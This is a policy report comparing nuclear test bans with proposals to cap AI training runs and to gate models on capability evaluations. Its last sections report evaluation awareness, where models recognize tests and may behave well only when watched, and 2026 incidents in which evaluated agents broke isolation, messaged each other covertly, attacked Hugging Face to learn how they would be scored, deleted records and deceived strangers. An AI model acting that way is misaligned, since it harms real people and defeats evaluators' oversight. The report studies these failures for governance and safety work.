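When the United States still tested nuclear weapons, its designers built a device, exploded it to see whether it worked, and changed it if it did not. Since the 1990s the country has relied instead on stockpile stewardship, a program of laboratory experiments, inspections and computer simulation. When Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in 1997, he promised to consider withdrawing from it if the government could no longer certify the safety or reliability of its warheads. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but stockpile stewardship continued.

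Péczeli and Goodwin compare the method to the design of a suspension bridge, which engineers do not test by loading it until it collapses. In a modern warhead, a first nuclear explosion sets off a second, larger one. Scientists estimate how weak the first explosion might become as the weapon ages, and how weak it could be and still set off the second. They also estimate how wrong each figure might be. If the gap between the two figures comfortably exceeds their combined uncertainty, scientists can certify the warhead without exploding it.

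Stewardship can find faults that nuclear tests missed. Péczeli and Goodwin describe an old warhead that failed badly in a test, but the test did not show why. Its designers raised the yield enough to pass the next test without fixing the flaw. Years later, scientists using the new stewardship tools found the cause and corrected it.

Some weapon scientists have never accepted simulation as a substitute for testing. In 1997 Robert Barker, an assistant to the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the Senate that the program would never give the country as much confidence in its weapons as testing did. Two retired Los Alamos scientists, John Hopkins and David Sharp, argued in 2018 that the scientific basis for judging American warheads was eroding without tests to check it. Péczeli and Goodwin answer that laboratory directors and military commanders have certified the stockpile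 every year, and that the National Academies found in 2012 that the program had done better than expected.

Goodwin designed nuclear tests and later led the certification of Livermore's weapons, so he knows the subject thoroughly but is also defending work he directed. The annual certifications have a similar weakness, since the laboratories judge their own program and have not checked their judgment against a nuclear explosion since 1992. Their case is still strong for designs the United States has already tested, because they can compare simulations with the results of over 1,000 explosions, more than any other country has conducted.

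New designs are harder to certify. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, told the Senate in 1997 that an entirely new warhead probably could not meet the standards of the day without nuclear tests, though modified versions of tested designs might. In 1999, Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that the United States had many tested designs it had never turned into weapons. He believed some could provide new military capabilities without further tests.

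In the mid-2000s the laboratories tried to develop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design based closely on past tests. Officials were confident that they could certify it without exploding one, but Congress cut off the money. By early 2020 the United States had fielded a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead, which gave the Navy a new option without a nuclear test. It remains doubtful whether a design unlike any tested before could be certified without a test, and Péczeli and Goodwin accept that certifying it would be harder.

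### Limits on missile flight tests

Nuclear test bans do not cover the missiles that carry warheads, but other treaties limited these missiles, often by restricting flight tests. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed each side to flight-test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or weight differed by more than five percent from a type already tested. Each side could modernize its existing missiles within those margins.

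The definition led to a dispute, as the undefined term in the CTBT later did. The Soviet Union tested one missile as its permitted new type and then tested the SS-25, which it called a modernized version of an older missile. The United States said the SS-25 exceeded the five percent allowance and was a second new type. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries said they would respect its main limits. President Reagan abandoned those limits in 1986.

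Missile flight tests are closer to deployment than most nuclear tests are. A new missile usually flies many times before it enters service, often in nearly the form that soldiers will use. Rivals can track the flights with radars, ships and satellites, and record the engineering data the missile transmits. SALT II forbade either side to encode those data in ways that made compliance harder to verify. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, the treaty also counted every launcher for that type as carrying them.

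The rule on new missiles covered both flight-testing and deployment, so neither country could lawfully field a second new type by skipping the tests. The CTBT does not ban deployment, so a state willing to trust an untested warhead could deploy it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 applied earlier in development. It forbade the two countries to "develop, test, or deploy" certain missile defenses, including those based in space. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban on development began with field tests of a prototype. Each side could watch the other's field tests but not its laboratory research.

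### Testing since 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023. It remained a signatory, said it was matching the American position, and promised not to test unless the United States did. An anniversary article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), reports that the Russian government blames Washington for keeping the treaty out of force.

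On October 30, 2025, President Trump said that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought he was referring to missiles. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. The following week, President Putin ordered officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests.

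New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. The next day, DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused China of carrying out a decoupled nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

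Independent evidence has not settled the matter. Liang reports that the International Monitoring System recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, on the day in question. Floyd said that both were far below the network's threshold and that the data could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. The evidence against Russia is also uncertain. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency raised the subject in 2019 but would say only that Russia had the "capability" to conduct very low-yield tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*.

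*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. These visits might resolve some questions that monitoring stations cannot. By that month, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it. As of early December 2026, no government had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in September 2017, though Trump had not withdrawn his threat to resume American testing.

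The head of the company that runs the Nevada site told Péczeli and Goodwin that a simple American test might take as little as six months to prepare if the president waived the usual regulations. A series of tests to develop a new weapon would take much longer.

### Designs, confidence and numbers

When the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began talks on a comprehensive test ban in 1977, some supporters hoped it would lead to disarmament, because they thought nuclear powers could not maintain or modernize their arsenals without tests. Others expected a ban to slow the improvement of weapons while leaving deterrence intact, and they have largely been right.

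Nuclear arsenals grew and shrank for reasons other than test bans. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, four years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. By outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile rose from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Both later fell steeply, mainly because the two governments agreed to cuts or announced them in parallel. China has greatly expanded its arsenal since its last acknowledged test in 1996, and DiNanno expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. India and Pakistan are each thought to have well over 100 warheads, although neither has tested since 1998.

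The bans had more effect on what kinds of weapon a state could trust. Under the treaties of 1963 and 1974, experienced nuclear powers could still prove new designs underground, with some limits on yield and on the study of effects. The end of full testing in the 1990s was a much tighter restriction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that states cannot deploy new models with full confidence without testing them. The American experience supports this for designs that differ greatly from tested ones, but not for modifications of proven warheads. A country that has run few tests has less data, so the same ban restricts its designers more.

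## The training run as the test: proposals of 2023 and 2024

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the letter now has 31,810 signatures.

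The Institute wanted companies and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules for AI development, which outside auditors would then check. If companies did not pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter describes its demand as "not a pause on AI development in general." Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. Nuclear test bans likewise allowed countries to keep existing weapons and continue laboratory work.

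However, the letter does not cite a test ban. Its examples of technologies that societies have paused are human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities. The Future of Life Institute newsletter that announced the letter cited two documents from nuclear history, but both concern the use of a finished bomb. In these documents, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945, Manhattan Project scientists argued against an unannounced atomic attack on Japan.

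The demand had a practical flaw, because nobody can measure how powerful a system is until it exists. The Institute's answers refer instead to models "larger than GPT-4," and a developer knows the size of a run in advance. Later proposals also used size in place of power, setting their limits in FLOP.

Developers did not pause. In 2025 the Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most or all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and until the public supports it. The proposed ban is defined by what the AI can do, and the statement sets no limit on the size of training runs.

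### Compute thresholds in law

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required reports from developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its duties for developers have applied since August 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

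In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review these laws alongside proposals for treaties. They describe a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out models that may be dangerous, leaving later checks to determine whether they are. Neither the American order nor the European act set a maximum size for a training run. A government that relies on such a threshold wants to know about large runs and attach duties to them, not ban them.

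*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggests that countries could also announce the start of large training runs to each other. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which requires each side to warn the other of dangerous naval maneuvers.

The order, the act and the California bill all let officials change the threshold, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests did not need such revisions, because a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy in any year.

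### Early drafts of a global cap

Most drafters of international agreements chose lower compute thresholds than the lawmakers did. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested regulating models above 10^24 FLOP and having an international organization certify that each state enforced common standards. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid any run above 2.5 × 10^25. An open letter of October 2023, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asked for global thresholds that would fall over time.

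PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Its other two criteria were the number of parameters and whether a model's capabilities were likely to exceed GPT-4's. It acknowledged that capabilities are hard to predict, which would make the last criterion hard to enforce.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a complete treaty with two thresholds. Developers above the lower one, 10^21 FLOP, would have to follow safety and security rules, and nobody could exceed the higher one, 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, explains that 10^24 was chosen because most AI development needs far less computation and because the leading systems of the time already matched or surpassed people on a variety of intellectual tasks.

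| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What follows above it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluation and incident reports | In force |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Safety evaluations decide whether work may go on | No treaty |
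| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | International standards | No treaty |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train | No treaty |
| Bilge, upper limit | 2.5 × 10^25 | A complete ban | No treaty |
| Miotti | 10^21 | Safety and security rules | No treaty |
| Miotti, upper limit | 10^24 | A complete ban | No treaty |

The imagined model with 70 billion parameters, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would fall below the American and European thresholds. But Bilge's treaty would allow only the joint laboratory to train it, and Miotti's would prohibit anyone from training it.

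The thresholds also differ in how conspicuous a training run at each would be. With H100 chips running at half their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for almost eight months, and a run of 10^24 would occupy them for a little over two days. A single chip could reach 10^21 in about 23 days. A government would therefore struggle to find an unreported run at Miotti's lower threshold.

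Miotti's upper limit would go well beyond stopping training by requiring states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it. This is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapon, than to a test ban. Miotti names that convention as a source, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Bilge's draft, but does not name any test ban.

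The ban on possession, read literally, would cover models that companies had already trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 by mid-2025, and it kept 10^24 as its own limit on training.

Miotti's treaty would also require states to ban human-level AI, however little computation it took, and to rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run at the threshold or cutting off access to a dangerous model. The ban could end once a new international agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

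### Why a frontier run resembles a test

A developer carries out a record-breaking training run partly to learn what the resulting model can do. Researchers can extrapolate from small runs to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that such extrapolations could not reliably forecast the model's capabilities. The designers of Castle Bravo similarly had a theory and earlier results, but they badly underestimated the device's yield and learned the actual figure only by detonating it.

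Frontier runs are also too large to repeat casually. They generally require a sizable company or a government, and the chips have what Shavit calls a "large physical and logistical footprint." There are therefore few organizations to watch, as there were with nuclear testing.

Shavit's main subject is how a government could check that nobody had broken a rule on large runs. The proposed system has three parts:

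1. Software built into each specialized chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer would keep a record of every run, including its data and settings, so that inspectors could confirm that the recorded run really produced the saved weights.
3. Governments would track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could assemble a hidden stock.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips. They could learn how much computation a run used or whether its data included certain material, without requiring the developer to hand over the model. The scheme had gaps even in 2023, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features.

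Seismic stations can record an underground nuclear test without the tester's cooperation, but Shavit's inspectors would need access to the chips. Even a government that knew where every data center was could not easily tell the training of a useful model from that of a harmful one, because both use the same hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judges that inspectors could verify, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer has and how much of it goes to training. That would be enough to enforce a cap on the size of training runs, if countries let the inspectors in.

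### Which verification lessons carry over

Baker studied how states have verified nuclear treaties and asked what could work for rules on large training runs. Baker cautiously concluded that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that states have already managed. Much of that preparation still had to be done, including developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

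The most direct lesson is that states could account for specialized AI chips as they already do for nuclear material, by declaring them for inspectors to check. Baker estimates very roughly that the direct cost of inspecting the chips would be similar to or lower than the cost states accept for nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had about $150 million to spend on nuclear inspections in 2022.

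Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while a soft cover hid the warheads' technical details. Baker thinks AI companies could accept inspections if they had comparable protection for their weights and data.

A third lesson is to begin with a limited system and expand it. The IAEA's first inspections covered only research reactors. During the 1960s they grew to cover all the nuclear facilities a state declared, but inspectors still had little power to look elsewhere. Iraq exploited this weakness by pursuing a bomb in buildings next to declared sites, which became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states then agreed to wider inspections. Checks limited to declared data centers would leave a training cap open to similar evasion.

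These lessons come mostly from treaties on nuclear material and on the size of arsenals. Test bans contribute much less, although Baker finds no clear, prominent violation of any of them and notes that the International Monitoring System detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But a training run produces nothing that the system's stations could detect. Baker also sees no obvious AI counterpart to the stray particles that let inspectors find secret uranium enrichment. A training cap would therefore need inspections like those at uranium plants, even if its purpose were to prevent something like a test.

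### Training as production

Shavit also compares training to uranium enrichment, with chips in place of centrifuges. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long operators run them and how they arrange them, so inspectors have to tell the two uses apart.

Klyman and Piliero find one important physical similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, which is also in how they are produced. Both require scarce physical inputs, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a large model. Few countries can enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and in 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power. Klyman and Piliero treat the bomb and the trained model as the end products.

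Klyman and Piliero argue that the important similarities stop there. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors have a line to enforce. No such line separates a model that helps chemists find medicines from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border in secret, but a model can spread as soon as someone releases it. They also count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. They conclude that countries should concentrate on rules for how they use AI, although they accept that controls on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models.

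The best reason to classify training as production is that a training run leaves a model as well as data, while a nuclear test leaves only data. Shavit adds that anyone who obtains the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. A company that secretly breaks a training cap already has the model the cap was meant to prevent, whereas a state that secretly breaks a nuclear test ban still has to build its weapons.

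The stage of bomb-making that training resembles is less clear. Pretraining alone is more like producing fissile material, because a base model needs further work before it is very useful. Training as a whole, including post-training, is more like building the bomb. The second comparison has become more apt as developers have added more capability after pretraining.

Both comparisons fail to account for copying. A limit on bomb production also limits the size of an arsenal, but the model from one training run can be copied any number of times. Hatz's review reports a related point from Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on computing hardware but accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

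*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, questions whether chips are scarce enough for the nuclear comparison to be useful. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and argues that better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage. Export controls may still slow a rival down despite smuggling, and the commentary itself says they can buy time.

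The same commentary makes an argument that also counts against the test comparison. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, so its first successful test can mark a sharp break. But the value of AI rises gradually with performance, and a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't change its owner's standing in the same way. According to the commentary, superintelligence might create such a break, but this is unproven. If superintelligence did, the training run that first produced it would be much more like a first nuclear test than any run so far.

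### What the literature compares with a test

Researchers have not settled on an equivalent of the nuclear test, judging by Hatz's review of 43 works, which gives little sign that they have looked for one. The works draw mainly on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, treaties that limited missiles, and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Those that match parts of AI with parts of nuclear technology usually compare chips with fissile material.

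Hatz's account mentions a nuclear test only as a date. Several works study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first test in 1945, when scientists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had one. Hatz says this period implicitly stands for the present, when researchers expect much more powerful AI. The test would then correspond to the arrival of such a system, but the comparison doesn't settle whether the system arrives when training ends, when an evaluation reveals its abilities or when someone first uses it.

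The review may have missed works that draw the comparison. Hatz searched for works in English with terms such as "arms control," "nonproliferation" and "IAEA," and the search terms listed as examples do not include nuclear testing. Baker's study, one of the 43, covers test bans, but for their verification methods. The comparison's absence from the review still suggests that it was marginal in research on AI governance before the treaty drafts of 2025 used it.

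### The training run against the six features

Measured against the six features of a nuclear test, a training run has a mixed record:

| Feature of a nuclear test | Does a training run have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals whether the design works | Mostly | The run shows whether a design succeeds at full size, but evaluators still have to find out what the model can do |
| It is separate from making the weapon | No | The run produces the weights |
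| It is a discrete event | Partly | Pretraining has a start and an end, but later training has no natural stopping point |
| Outsiders can detect it | Partly | Large data centers are conspicuous, but inspectors need access to confirm a run |
| It is not itself fielding | Yes | A company can train a model and never put it into service |
| It can do harm while it happens | Barely, so far | No run has done harm comparable to Bravo's fallout |

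The harm people fear from training comes almost entirely from the resulting model. Miotti's plan to stop a run in progress makes sense because a partly trained model might already be dangerous, but the danger would still come from the model. Campaigners for a training cap have no equivalent of fallout to point to and must rely on forecasts.

The training run differs from a nuclear test on the second feature, and this difference matters most for policy, because any cap on learning from large runs is also a cap on making large models.

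A training run also resembles a nuclear test more closely if nobody has done a similar run before. The comparison with Trinity is closest when a developer trains a model with far more computation than any earlier run, because nobody knows quite what will come out. A company that repeats a known method at a familiar size learns much less and mainly gains a model. The 2023 letter addressed the first kind of run, because it asked companies not to go beyond the most powerful model then available. A cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 would have stopped both kinds, including many runs whose results developers could predict fairly well from the dozens of larger models that already existed.

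## The capability evaluation as the test, 2023 to 2026

When a training run ends, the developer knows only part of what the model can do. Capability evaluations reveal much of the rest. The evaluations most relevant to the nuclear comparison test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

### From task to score to decision

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a document that reports a model's evaluation results. Some of the evaluations concerned biological and chemical weapons, for which Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System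 Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, placed that model between the two thresholds.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having people use it on a research problem, either about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare earths, and having graders score their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. For work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

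Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. It released the model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, inspectors could compare a measured yield with a limit of 150 kilotons. There is no such limit to compare with a feasibility score of 3, so deciding whether it crosses the threshold requires judgment.

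Cybersecurity evaluations are often "capture-the-flag" challenges. The evaluator hides a piece of data, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. Developers usually switch off the filters that block attacks in released models, to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic concedes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that switching off the filters is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

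### How evaluations became the gate

Companies tested models for dangers before 2023, but had made few promises about what they would do with the results. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to apply stricter safeguards to models with more dangerous capabilities, and to pause training if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that still rated critical.

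Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Governments began to evaluate models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a large evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its purpose is to tell governments which capabilities of frontier systems may pose risks.

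Under the company frameworks, a bad enough evaluation result could stop training as well as release. For the recent Claude models, the results have instead determined safeguards and access. The companies write the thresholds, run many of the evaluations and judge the outcome, and they can revise the thresholds later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a review before internal deployment, so review is no longer limited to public release.

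### Why an evaluation resembles a nuclear test

Evaluation is the only stage of AI development done solely to find out what a model can do. Training produces the weights and release brings in customers, though people learn from both. An evaluation does not change the weights. The developer has already made the model, just as the Manhattan Project had built the Trinity device before testing it, and must decide whether to rely on it.

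The closest nuclear equivalent of a dangerous-capability evaluation is the safety experiment. The people who ran safety experiments hoped for no nuclear yield, just as a company that tests whether its model can help make a weapon hopes for a low score. Trinity's scientists hoped for a large explosion, so Trinity is a better match for the coding or mathematics tests that developers run on the same models, where a high score means that the design has succeeded.

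### What a ban on evaluations would do

A nuclear test ban works by keeping designers from learning whether a new weapon will function. A ban on evaluations would also limit knowledge, but the model would be just as capable and ready for use. Its developer would know less about which safeguards it needed, and outsiders would know less about the danger. This ignorance might not last long, because users would discover many of the model's abilities, including some harmful ones, through ordinary work.

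A ban on every kind of measurement might slow development, since developers use scores to choose between training methods. But such a ban would be very hard to write, because any developer who gives a model a task and reads the answer has measured something.

Proposals for controlling AI therefore tend to require evaluations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before deploying the model widely.

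Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants more evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. The evaluators would assess the training process as well as finished models. His plan would slow the improvement of AI capabilities, but he does not call for a halt to training.

A requirement to test also reverses the inspector's job, from detecting explosions that a test ban forbids to confirming that a required evaluation took place and that its result is genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers countries that evaluate each other's models, for instance to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. Inspectors would need to be sure that they had the right model and not a weaker substitute, both sides would have to protect their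 secrets, and the evaluation would have to measure what it was supposed to. Secure hardware could help with the first two problems, but not with the third.

Inspectors would struggle to find an evaluation that a developer chose to hide, and seismic stations and satellites would not help them. Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, and a single evaluation can be far smaller. An evaluation also involves running a trained model on chosen tasks, so the computation looks much like ordinary use.

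### What a score can miss

The frameworks assume that a model's behavior in an evaluation is a guide to its behavior elsewhere. That assumption is now harder to defend because recent models often recognize that they may be in a test. AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is.

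Anthropic uses a narrower measure. An investigator examines each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The share of transcripts with such a score was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

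These numbers do not measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The omission makes good audit results harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it has recognized the test.

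A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's testing of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The evaluation group Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both recognize tests and deceive people could appear harmless under evaluation and act differently after release.

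This problem affects capability scores less than behavior scores. A model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have known how to get the model's best work, or the model may have held back in response to being tested, which a warhead cannot do.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The evaluation used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

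These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

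According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in reinforcement learning runs in May and June used a shared software store as a message board and as a way to reach the internet. The intrusion into Hugging Face came in July, during capability evaluations. A technical report from OpenAI adds that the model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and internet access existed. METR's investigation did not cover the training incidents.

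OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The evaluation was therefore not a final check on a product.

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, in which it found three incidents. A fourth turned up in August. According to Anthropic's later assessment, all four happened in cybersecurity evaluations that it regularly runs before release. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, found no other cases as serious.

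AISI had an incident of its own between July 25 and 28. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, and had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

| Models and date | Stage | What was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research models, May 2026 | Training runs | OpenAI's shared software store; one agent also used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential |
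| OpenAI's research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Capability evaluation | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories, another company's application and an OpenAI research cluster |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Capability evaluation | Systems of outside organizations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Capability evaluation | A real company's database, from which the model copied user data and deleted records |
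| Claude Mythos 5 | Capability evaluation | 15 systems that installed malicious software, and a security company's database |
| Anthropic research model | Capability evaluation | One company's online application |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Capability evaluation by AISI | An open-source project and people on the code-sharing site GitHub |

AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions of Mythos 5 as having affected real people and organizations. Both can be true, because the agent sent strangers deceptive messages and tried to get malicious code into a public project, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

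Impossible or broken tasks contributed to several of these incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI had set up some of its runs incorrectly, so the task appeared to have no legitimate solution. In an earlier case that AISI described, a model given an accidentally impossible challenge tried to reach the systems running the evaluation from an outside service. It did no damage. However, AISI notes that some agents in the July incident misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

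### What the evaluators learned

On July 30, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It withdrew that reading within six weeks, in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

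Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* when they recreated AISI's evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A model's awareness of tests can therefore make results look either worse or better than they should, and neither error is easy to measure.

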